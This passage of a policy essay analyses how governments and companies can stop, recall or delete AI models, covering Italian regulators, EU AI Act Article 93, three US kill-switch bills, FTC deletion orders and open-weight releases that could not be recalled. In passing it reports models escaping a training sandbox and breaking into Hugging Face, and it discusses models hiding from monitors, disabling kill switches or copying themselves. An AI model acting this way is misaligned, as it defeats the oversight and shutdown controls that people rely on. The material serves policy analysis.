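OpenAI worked to regain its Italian users from the first days of Italy's ban on ChatGPT. DeepSeek told the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, that it had no interest in Italy. Its chatbot is free, so losing Italian users would have cost it little revenue, and most of them could still use the chatbot through its website.

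DeepSeek's dealings with the AGCM, the competition authority, complicate this explanation, because the company negotiated over its treatment of Italian consumers after claiming not to operate in Italy. The AGCM was investigating whether DeepSeek adequately warned users about "hallucinations", false statements that a model presents as fact. DeepSeek's lawyers in Milan offered commitments in September 2025 (their letter is an annex to AGCM's *PS12942* (2025)). GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence* reports that the authority accepted commitments on better information for users and closed the case on 16 December.

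How much DeepSeek had to concede probably explains much of the difference. Better warnings about hallucinations are easy to add. To satisfy the Garante, DeepSeek would have had to accept that the GDPR applied to it, appoint a representative in the EU and protect or move the data it stored in China. Those concessions would have mattered in every EU country. DeepSeek also can't rely on the ruling that helped OpenAI, because without a recognised base in the EU it has no lead regulator to take over the case.

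Published conditions clearly helped OpenAI by giving it a list of requirements and a deadline. But the Garante wrote that list only after OpenAI had met with the regulator and offered concrete measures, so the conditions were partly a result of cooperation. DeepSeek could have worked out most of what it needed to fix from the violations the Garante listed, but it had no assurance that fixing them would end the order, and it gave the regulator little reason to offer one.

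Outsiders could also check the main conditions, which helped. Anyone in Italy could open ChatGPT and see whether the privacy notice, the opt-out form and the age question were there. Anyone could ask Grok to undress a person in a test photograph, though one refusal doesn't show that it will refuse the next request. The Garante had no comparable way to inspect DeepSeek's servers in China. Even with OpenAI, it restored access based on what it could see on the website. It left what happened to people's data during training to an investigation that has now continued for more than three years after the ban ended.

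## Laws and bills that let governments stop a model

Italy's Garante stopped ChatGPT under a privacy law, and the US Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 under an export law. Legislators wrote neither law with frontier models in mind. The EU's AI Act covers such models directly, and since 2 August 2026 it has let the European Commission ask for a model to be restricted, withdrawn or recalled. In the United States, members of Congress proposed three bills in the summer of 2026 that deal with emergency shutdowns: the AI Kill Switch Act, the AI Emergency Button Act and the FRONTIER Act. The bills differ on who should control a shutdown, and the two that give the government control also differ on whether an order ever has to end.

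### Withdrawal and recall in EU law

The European Commission's *Article 3*, the AI Act's list of definitions, defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. It defines recall as any measure that aims to get a system back from the organisations already using it, take it out of service or disable it.

Suppose a company sells a scheduling assistant that forty hospitals use and ten more have ordered. Under the EU's definitions, a withdrawal stops the ten deliveries but lets the forty hospitals keep using the assistant, while a recall switches it off in all forty. The EU's term "withdrawal" is narrower than everyday usage, in which "withdrawing" a model usually means that everyone loses it. Neither definition specifies how long the measure lasts, so either measure could be temporary or permanent.

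Both definitions apply to AI systems, but the Commission's stop power applies to general-purpose models, which the Act treats separately. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, and companies build it into systems such as the hospital assistant. The Act's list of definitions doesn't cover the recall or withdrawal of a model, and the 2026 amendments left the two existing definitions unchanged, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*. The natural solution is to apply the same definitions to models.

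The distinction between withdrawal and recall matters little for a model that runs only on its developer's servers. The developer could refuse new European customers and keep serving existing ones, which would be a withdrawal, or close the service to all of them, which would be both a withdrawal and a recall. The distinction matters much more when customers hold copies of the weights, because the developer can stop supplying new copies but can't disable the ones customers already have.

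### The Commission's power to request a stop

The stop power is in the European Commission's *Article 93*, and it has applied since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. It lets the Commission ask a provider, meaning the company that puts a model on the market, to do any of three things "where necessary and appropriate":

- comply with its basic duties under the Act, such as documenting the model;
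- reduce a risk, if an official evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, which is large-scale harm that stems from the abilities of the most advanced models;
- restrict the model's supply in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

A case would probably start with the evaluation. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that handles these models, can appoint independent experts and demand access to a model's API or even its source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine.

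The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Italy's competition authority closed its DeepSeek case in a similar way. Anthropic also made promises to the US government before Fable 5 came back, but the Commerce Department had no comparable procedure for making them enforceable.

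If the dialogue fails or the Commission skips it, the Commission can request the measure. Although the Act calls this a request, Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

Article 93 ties risk reduction to the result of an evaluation but, oddly, requires only that its strongest measures, withdrawal and recall, be necessary and appropriate. The Commission would still be unwise to withdraw a major model without an evaluation to show a court. The article also sets no maximum length for a measure, no condition for restarting the model, and no procedure for lifting a measure once the provider has fixed the problem. A binding commitment could fill some of these gaps, since the Commission and the provider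 would have to write down what the provider must do.

The Commission's power under Article 93 has two other limits. It covers only supply in the EU, so a provider could comply and keep serving users elsewhere, as OpenAI did when it blocked only Italy. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If the power had applied in June, the Commission could have used it against Fable 5 in Europe. But it would struggle to use it against a training run or a model that only the developer's staff can use, which make up most of what OpenAI paused in 2026.

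### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) require large AI companies to maintain a working off switch and order them to use it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. Its number is H.R. 9917, according to *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a campaign page by 5 Calls. The bill does not require companies to submit their systems for testing before release, contrary to the page's claim.

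The bill covers only companies that meet three conditions. The company must operate an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices, or a product that contains such a system. It must offer that technology to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar. It and its affiliates together must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. DHS would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the law's passage and every year after that.

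The conditions depend on who operates and sells a model, so the bill as worded could cover a cloud company that serves another developer's model. This addresses Ansari's worry about rules that apply only to developers. But the bill would not cover a new developer until the year after its sales passed $500 million, however capable its model was, or a developer that only publishes weights for others to download. Lieu acknowledged the gap for open-weight models in remarks reproduced by his office, calling them "a difficult problem" and leaving open whether a later version might include them in an alert system.

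Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model's inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. They would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. In writing the detailed rules, DHS would have to consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", which closely resembles the taxonomy of O'Brien and colleagues. The framework runs from slowing a model down or disabling one of its capabilities to moving customers onto a backup or an earlier version. DHS would not have to adopt it, and could require nothing beyond the four basic abilities.

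Companies can mostly stop inference already for models on sale. Anthropic took two models offline worldwide in under seven hours on 12 June. The requirement would matter more inside the laboratories, where OpenAI's automatic halt failed on 20 September. Reinforcement learning involves inference, so a duty to be able to stop inference could cover that kind of failure if DHS applied it to unreleased models.

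### What would trigger a shutdown order

DHS could give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. It would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but wouldn't need their agreement. The bill recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and at least 10 people die or the damage reaches $100 million;
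- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights.

Only the second of the bill's four triggers requires any harm, although The Next Web called the threshold a high bar, "at least on paper", and Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* described a power to act when a deployed model "causes catastrophic harm". A coding agent that hides a failed test from its monitor has concealed an action, so DHS could in principle respond with an order. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, which would make a full shutdown over one hidden test hard to defend, but DHS would make that judgement in the first instance.

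The triggers are narrow in that they cover only past events, so DHS could not act on a forecast. If evaluators found that a model could help design a pathogen but nobody had yet used it that way, DHS would have no covered incident to respond to.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in might not count

The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". This is sensible because developers deliberately provoke models into bad behaviour to find their weaknesses, and a company that risked a shutdown order each time it succeeded would have reason to test less.

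But the break-in at Hugging Face began in such a test and mostly involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release. So OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was structured testing and that DHS had no power to act.

The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and DHS could reply that the environment was clearly no longer controlled once the models were inside another company's systems. It could also argue that the break-in happened outside the test, even if it started there. However, the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, and nothing in that phrase requires a controlled environment. A court could rule either way, and it would be better to settle the question before an emergency.

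The incident of 20 September might be easier to bring under the bill, although it did far less damage. The model got around an internet restriction during a training run, which isn't obviously a test. OpenAI could answer that reinforcement learning has much the same structure as a test because it also consists of tasks and scores. If that argument failed, the bill would cover this incident, in which a model asked a chatbot some questions, but possibly not the one in which models broke into another company.

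*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) nevertheless presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face incident and to the export-control order on Anthropic's models. The bill is a poor fit for the export-control case too. Commerce acted because researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and nobody had reported a model pursuing its own goals or causing deaths. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, so the drafters probably wrote the exclusion without that case in mind. They could fix the exclusion by limiting it to events that stay inside the test environment.

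### A stop without an end date

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (records of what the model did), tell users how the order affects them where practical, and confirm to DHS that it had complied. DHS would then have to verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or other technical evidence.

These duties improve on the cases of 2026. Preserving the weights keeps every stop technically reversible and would give investigators the evidence they need to work out what went wrong. Verification would give the public independent evidence that a model had stopped. During OpenAI's pauses, the public had little more than the company's word.

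But the bill has few rules on how an order ends. It sets no maximum length and doesn't require DHS to state the conditions for a restart or review the order periodically. The company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider. The order stays in force while DHS considers the request, and the request fails if DHS doesn't decide within five days. The company also has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington.

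Suppose that DHS orders a shutdown at noon on a Monday, and the company's engineers need three months to repair the model. The company has until noon on Wednesday to ask for reconsideration, and by the following Monday DHS has either answered or refused by not answering. By the time the model is repaired, the deadlines for requesting reconsideration and petitioning a court have both passed, and the bill gives the company no procedure for showing that the danger is over. DHS could still lift the order, but the company would have to wait for an official to decide that enough had changed, much as Anthropic did in June.

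The fine for defying an order is up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. That would cripple a company just above the coverage threshold of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. It would deter the largest developers less, because a model that brings in more than $7.3 billion a year earns more than $20 million a day, so the revenue from keeping it running would exceed the fine. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order, and a company that ignored the court would risk much more than the fine.

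### Senator Kennedy's switch in company hands

The AI Emergency Button Act, a bill from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require any advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch. Companies, not the government, would decide when to use it, according to Anews, so the bill avoids most questions about government orders. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected.

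The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reported that Paul had "officially killed" the attempt. His objection ended the shortcut, but the bill could still go through committee and an ordinary vote. Its prospects there were poor. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, had reported the day before that the Senate had no timetable for a vote on this bill, a safety bill from Josh Hawley, or Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence.

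Kennedy's approach gives officials no way to misuse the switch, and it requires no triggers, hearings or appeals. It also adds the least, because most companies can already turn their models off but may lack a reason to. Kennedy's bill would not have changed the dispute over Fable 5, because Anthropic had a switch and disagreed with officials about whether to use it.

### The FRONTIER Act's expiring orders

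The most detailed proposal is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Most of the bill concerns safety plans, outside auditors and incident reports, but Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

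The bill defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The risk is imminent if it is present or impending.

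Unlike DHS under the AI Kill Switch Act, Commerce could therefore act before anyone was hurt, and it could stop training. The order could cover the whole model or only certain users, purposes or safeguards. It would also apply to versions the developer makes by further training, and to later models trained largely on the original's outputs. The developer could still move its chips to unrelated models, as OpenAI did in August.

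An order would begin as a provisional one, based on a preliminary judgement. Commerce would have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. Suppose that it serves a provisional order on 1 March:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The provisional order takes effect |
| 11 March | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
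| 10 April | Last day for Commerce to decide, if the developer asked on 11 March |
| 14 April | Commerce issues a final order, with written findings |
| 15 April | The provisional order would have lapsed, after 45 days |
| 13 July | The final order lapses after 90 days, unless Commerce renews it |

A developer that asks for its hearing earlier gets an earlier decision, and the provisional order lapses seven days after that decision if Commerce hasn't issued a final order. At the hearing, Commerce has to share the information it relied on and show that the evidence supports the order. Commerce can renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each, so a stop could last for years, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that point.

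The order must also state the criteria for lifting it and, where a repair is possible, what the developer has to do. Commerce must lift the order once those criteria are met or the imminent risk has gone. The developer can apply to have it lifted at any time and gets an answer within 14 days. Four members of the House asked Lutnick for these things in June.

The weakest part is access to the courts. No court could review a provisional order until Commerce had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A provisional order could have covered the entire 18-day suspension of Fable 5. Legion LegalTech's claim that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers would then have had to wait for a final order, and might never have been heard because the suspension ended first. The developer would get an expedited hearing, but before an official of the department that issued the order. The need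 for speed is a reasonable excuse for postponing judicial review by a few days, but a weaker one for postponing it by six weeks.

Section 8 would have applied to the models in the Hugging Face incident more easily than the AI Kill Switch Act, since it covers internal use and has no exclusion for tests. The break-in was a cyberattack without human oversight, but Commerce would have had difficulty showing a material and imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI also halted the work the day it traced the break-in to its models, which removed much of the urgency. An order might still have been useful for setting conditions on the restart.

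The penalty for breaking an order would be up to $10 million a day for each violation, half the DHS figure. But deliberate violations would also be a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, which executives are likely to take more seriously than a fine on their company.

### One route for federal orders

Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through Section 8. Any other such order would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. This is aimed at improvised measures such as Lutnick's letter, but it might not have prevented that one. Lutnick's stated reason was that foreign military intelligence might get hold of the models, and a future Commerce Secretary could give the same reason and deny that the order concerned catastrophic risk. The bill covers orders based "in substantial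 part" on such a risk, so the developer would have to persuade a court that this was the real motive.

The clause would also cause problems for the AI Kill Switch Act if Congress passed both House bills as they stand. No other law would authorise an order on these grounds unless it expressly referred to Section 8, which the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't. DHS could argue that it was responding to a past incident, not an imminent risk. But an incident serious enough for a shutdown usually suggests that another may follow, and a company facing fines of $20 million a day would have a strong incentive to argue this.

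The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. Emergency stop orders are not among the listed subjects. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws the clause targets, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

By September 2026 neither house of Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act. It had been before the House Energy and Commerce Committee since its introduction on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

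| | Who decides on a stop | What justifies it | How long it lasts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Necessary and appropriate | No limit set | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | DHS | An incident that has occurred | No limit set | Introduced on 23 July 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | The company's judgement | The company's choice | Blocked from fast passage on 16 September 2026 |
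| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | In House committee in September 2026 |

### Breadth

Paul's main objection to Kennedy's bill was that nobody could tell how far it would reach. He argued that AI will soon be in everything, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI first. Kennedy rejected that as another way to delay. He conceded that his bill was imperfect but insisted that it was necessary.

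Paul had a point about an open-ended mandate, but it applies less to the two House bills. A hospital that uses prescription software doesn't earn $500 million by selling access to a model, and neither do most companies that write such software. The AI Kill Switch Act also exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use, and it tells DHS to consider the burden on small businesses. The bigger uncertainty is that DHS could change what the Act covers each year.

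Supporters of the FRONTIER Act make a similar defence. Scott Franklin, a Florida congressman quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, says it covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". This is accurate for the bill's heavier duties, which depend on revenue and spending, but Section 8 applies to anyone who has trained or started training a frontier model, whatever their revenue. That seems right for an emergency power, because a model can be dangerous even if it has earned nothing. However, a small company would find it much harder than OpenAI to survive a 45-day stop.

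### Disruption

Shutting down a model can also cause harm if hospitals, banks or power companies depend on it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, DHS would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, and the graduated framework includes fallback to an earlier model. An order could also be limited to slowing a model down or cutting off one group of users.

The FRONTIER Act also allows partial orders, but it doesn't require Commerce to weigh the harm to customers before issuing one. The finding concerns only the danger from the model. The Secretary could therefore comply with the Act while suspending a model that helps run emergency call centres, without considering how the centres would operate without it.

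Mark Beall, the president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the AI Kill Switch Act, makes the opposite economic argument. He says that cars go fast because they have brakes, and that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers in riskier markets. This is a fair argument for having a switch, but it applies less to a government's use of one. A business deciding whether to build on a model may worry more about an order with no end date than about the lack of a switch.

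Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. But people can want companies to be able to shut a model down without agreeing that DHS should have the power to order a shutdown, or for how long.

### Misuse and resistance

Any official with the power to stop a model could use it to punish a company or favour its competitor. Of the two House bills, the FRONTIER Act offers more protection against this. It requires written reasons, published final orders and a hearing at which the government has to prove its case. The AI Kill Switch Act requires DHS to report its reasons to Congress, but it sets no deadline for the report and doesn't require DHS to publish the order. Three of its four triggers require no actual harm, so a hostile department could probably find a qualifying incident at almost any large developer.

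Outsiders might also misuse the switch by taking control of it and cutting off millions of customers at once. The AI Kill Switch Act directs DHS to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a model but does not specifically require anyone to protect the shutdown mechanism. The added danger is probably modest for models that developers already control through their servers, because an attacker who broke into those servers could already cut off customers today.

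Semafor doubted that a kill switch would be simple to implement, because capable models may detect that they can be switched off and can try to hide their motives, disable the switch or copy themselves elsewhere. The AI Kill Switch Act treats such behaviour as grounds for an order, but DHS would send the order to a company. If the model had already copied itself to machines outside the company's control, those copies would keep running even if the company fully obeyed.

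## Deletion orders and open-weight models that could not be taken back

A stop order also has no effect on copies of a model that other people hold. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to destroy models they built on wrongly obtained data. Those companies still controlled their models, and at least one has sworn that it complied. In 2024 Microsoft and Runway, a New York AI company, each took down an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. Other people's copies of both models stayed online.

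### The FTC's orders to destroy models

The FTC laid the groundwork for deletion orders in its 2019 case against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, according to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*. It applied the remedy more fully to Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum switched on face recognition for most users, gave them no way to turn it off, and kept photos it had promised to delete when people closed their accounts. The company settled in January 2021 without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC approved the final order on 6 May 2021, according to DisputeSoft.

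Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Everalbum had 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to close their accounts. It had 90 days to delete face embeddings (strings of numbers that describe a face) for which users had not given express consent. The same 90-day deadline applied to "Affected Work Product", meaning any model or algorithm Everalbum had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users.

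For each deletion, Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. A year later it had to file a sworn report on its compliance with the whole order. FTC staff could require the company to produce further records within ten days and could interview anyone there who agreed to talk. The order gave them no specific right to search the company's computers, although the agency kept its general powers to compel evidence.

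Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, reported in January 2022 that it had deleted the models. The law firm Mintz (2024) takes this as proof that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms. The report is only the company's word, but the threat of prosecution for perjury is a good reason to believe it. The FTC had promised to make the report public, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*, though publication gives outsiders no way to test the company's claim.

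The FTC has used the remedy several times since. In 2022 it settled with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data collected through the company's Kurbo app. Locke Lord (2024) describes three later cases:

| Company | Wrongly obtained data | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid (2023) | Biometric data | The data and the AI tools built with it |
| X-Mode Social (2024) | Location data | "Data Products", including any model or algorithm developed with the data |
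| Avast (2024) | Browsing data | AI models and algorithms derived from the data |

None of these orders concerned a frontier model, but CyberScoop points out that the FTC could use the same remedy against a large language model trained on improperly obtained data. Under the Everalbum wording, the developer would have to destroy the whole model even if an unlawful dataset supplied only 1 per cent of its training text (an invented figure), because the model would still have been built "in part" with that dataset.

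In earlier FTC cases, Google paid $170 million over children's data and Facebook paid $5 billion over its privacy controls, but both kept the algorithms they had developed with the data. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the Everalbum order an "important course correction", according to JOLT Digest. LexBlog doubts that deletion deters large companies, since they can collect new data and rebuild a model in days or weeks. That objection is reasonable for a face recognition tool, but a frontier model would take far longer and cost far more to rebuild, so deletion would be a much heavier penalty for its developer.

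Private plaintiffs have also asked courts to order AI models destroyed. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023 and asked for the destruction of GPT models and training sets that incorporate its articles. In a 2025 settlement with authors who had sued over pirated books, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models. Because the parties settled, the case left open whether a judge would order a developer to destroy a language model that millions of people use.

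### WizardLM-2

On 15 April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a language model that anyone could download. Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve every model before publication, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024). The WizardLM team said the next day that it had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. The team hadn't released a model for months and said it was unfamiliar with the new process, as Android Authority reported.

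Microsoft deleted the model within hours, but according to 404 Media, several people had already downloaded it, and they uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. A link to more copies appeared in the WizardLM team's Discord channel.

The hosting company OctoAI had already put WizardLM-2 online. It kept the model available as an experiment and ran its own toxicity test. WizardLM-2 was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral-8x22B, an open model from the French company Mistral. OctoAI listed it as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" because it planned to keep updating that entry with the best fine-tuned versions of Mixtral. Anyone searching for remaining copies under the name "WizardLM" could easily have missed this one.

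On 26 April a GitHub user published a list of copies of the deleted WizardLM models and asked readers to upload any others they still had (ethanc8, 2024, *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models*). The user advised caution because they had not verified that the copies were identical to the originals. Microsoft's deletion had removed the only source people could trust, so anyone who downloaded the models afterwards ran a greater risk of getting an altered version.

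The stakes were low because the missed test concerned offensive text and Mixtral itself was freely available. But Microsoft acted within a few hours, about as fast as a company can, and was still too late to take the model back. A company would have no more time to withdraw a model that could help someone build a weapon.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway created the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 with funding from Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take the model down as a leak of its intellectual property, then withdrew the request, as Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)* records. Runway's version stayed on the site.

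In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that LAION, a huge index of web images used to train image generators, contained links to child abuse images. They named an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for making explicit images. LAION's maintainers later cleaned up the index, but this did not change models already trained on it. David Thiel, who wrote the report, called for withdrawing "tainted models" that could still produce child abuse imagery.

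Runway removed the model from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained and did not mention child abuse.

Around that time, a Hugging Face user uploaded a 15.2-gigabyte backup to the same site (hyliu, *sd1.5backup*). On another model's page, muhammad-mujtaba-ai told people to switch to a different source (*runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*). In July 2025, the forum user aki0327 asked for help with a failed download (*runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*). Another user replied with the address of a repository that had the same content, so people could still get the model from Hugging Face eleven months after Runway had removed it from the site.

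The removal mostly inconvenienced people whose software downloaded the model from Runway's address, and they only had to change the address. Hugging Face could have searched for copies and deleted them, but other sites might then have hosted the model. When the model-sharing site Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people, users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

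An EU recall order for an open-weight release would run into the same problem. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the risk of misuse from such a release as "persistent and irreversible". It also counts permanence among the benefits of open models, because nobody can change or retire a model that a business or researcher depends on.

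### Why deletion is hard to prove

A company that deletes the main copy of a model's weights may still have others. Engineers save checkpoints (snapshots of a model during training), automatic systems make backups, and cloud hosts and partners may also have copies. The files are small enough to hide easily. The Stable Diffusion backup fits on a cheap memory stick. A model with 750 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up about 750 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which fits on a portable drive.

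Fine-tuned versions of a model are harder to trace, because fine-tuning produces a new file that keeps most of the original's abilities. The company behind the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Composer 2 would still work if Moonshot deleted all its copies of Kimi. The phrase "in whole or in part" in the Everalbum order would cover a company's own fine-tuned versions, but probably not those made by outsiders who had already obtained the model.

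Deleting a model would also not remove what other models had already learned from it through distillation, which means training on its answers. The resulting model contains none of the original's weights, so an inspector could not detect distillation by comparing the two files. Records of the requests might be the only evidence, and people can disagree about what they show. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Moonshot. Moonshot has said the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from changes to the architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

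An inspector can prove that a company failed to delete a model by finding one copy. Finding none proves much less, but the inspector could reduce the remaining doubt by asking for:

- a list of every saved version, checked against the training logs, with a digital fingerprint of each file;
- records of who copied the files and where to, including the cloud host's own records of when backups expired;
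- proof that the company has destroyed the encryption keys, if it stored the weights only in encrypted form;
- sworn statements from partners and customers who received copies;
- training records for the company's later models, to show which weights they started from and which models' answers they learned from;
- private interviews with the engineers who handled the weights.

The fingerprints would help find exact copies, but a file with a single changed weight has a different fingerprint. Destroying the encryption keys is probably the most convincing step because it also makes forgotten backups unreadable, but it works only if no unencrypted copy ever left the company's control. The company has to record much of this evidence before anyone orders a deletion, because it can't later reconstruct a list of copies it never tracked.

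Destroying a model can also destroy evidence about what it did. The Everalbum order therefore let the company keep material that a court or government agency required, if it told the FTC what it was keeping and why. Once that obligation ended, the company had 30 days to confirm the deletion. Developers that have promised to preserve their models' weights, as Anthropic has, would need a similar exception to that promise if a court ordered deletion.

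### How long a withdrawal keeps a capability out of reach

If a developer permanently withdraws a closed model (one whose weights it keeps private), the public may regain similar abilities when an open-weight model catches up. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the best open models released since January had trailed closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many test results. Its October 2025 estimate was three months.

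AISI tested only hacking ability, and in July 2026 reported a gap of four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated company networks, where a model must carry out a long attack without help, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these tests. In 2025 it measured gaps of six to ten months.

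A permanent withdrawal keeps an ability from the public for roughly the time an open model takes to match the closed one, minus the time the closed model was on sale. For example, if a closed model goes on sale on 1 January and an open model matches it four months later, on 1 May, withdrawing the closed model on 1 April keeps the ability from the public for one month.

| Time on sale before withdrawal | With a four-month lag | With a seven-month lag |
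|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Almost 4 months | Almost 7 months |
| 3 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| 6 months | No time | 1 month |
| 12 months | No time | No time |

The calculation assumes that the withdrawn model was the most capable at its release, that no rival sells an equivalent, and that nobody steals its weights. It also assumes that open developers keep publishing their best models and progress just as fast without the withdrawn one. That last assumption may be too pessimistic. If open developers were distilling the model, withdrawing it would end their access to new outputs for training and might lengthen the lag.

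The measured lag also describes only past progress. In June the blogger yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that GLM-5.2, with a score of 51 on another index, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 scored 60, and open models may not gain the next nine points in the same time. Interconnects adds that standard comparisons run models in simple test setups, without the coding software that developers train them to use, so the gap may be different in practice.

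Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026, offers a partial check. If the company had never restored it after the June suspension, lags of four and seven months would have put an open equivalent at around 9 October 2026 and 9 January 2027. For hacking ability, the October date was too early. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in mid-October the leading open model, GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier, before Fable 5's launch.

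The reason may be that Anthropic's Mythos models were an unusually large advance. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview, released in April, was much better than earlier models at writing exploits. An average lag may not apply to a jump that large. AISI says its results don't predict whether open models will make the same jump.

On 26 June, Uren (2026) argued that advances in open models had already made the dispute over Mythos moot. This was premature. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 as probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. Uren's argument is more persuasive over a year or two, because open models will probably have caught up with Mythos 5 by then, whatever Anthropic or the government does with it.

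A delay of several months can still help by giving defenders time to find and repair weaknesses. This work is urgent because widely available models can already help attackers. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It did so for six releases of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

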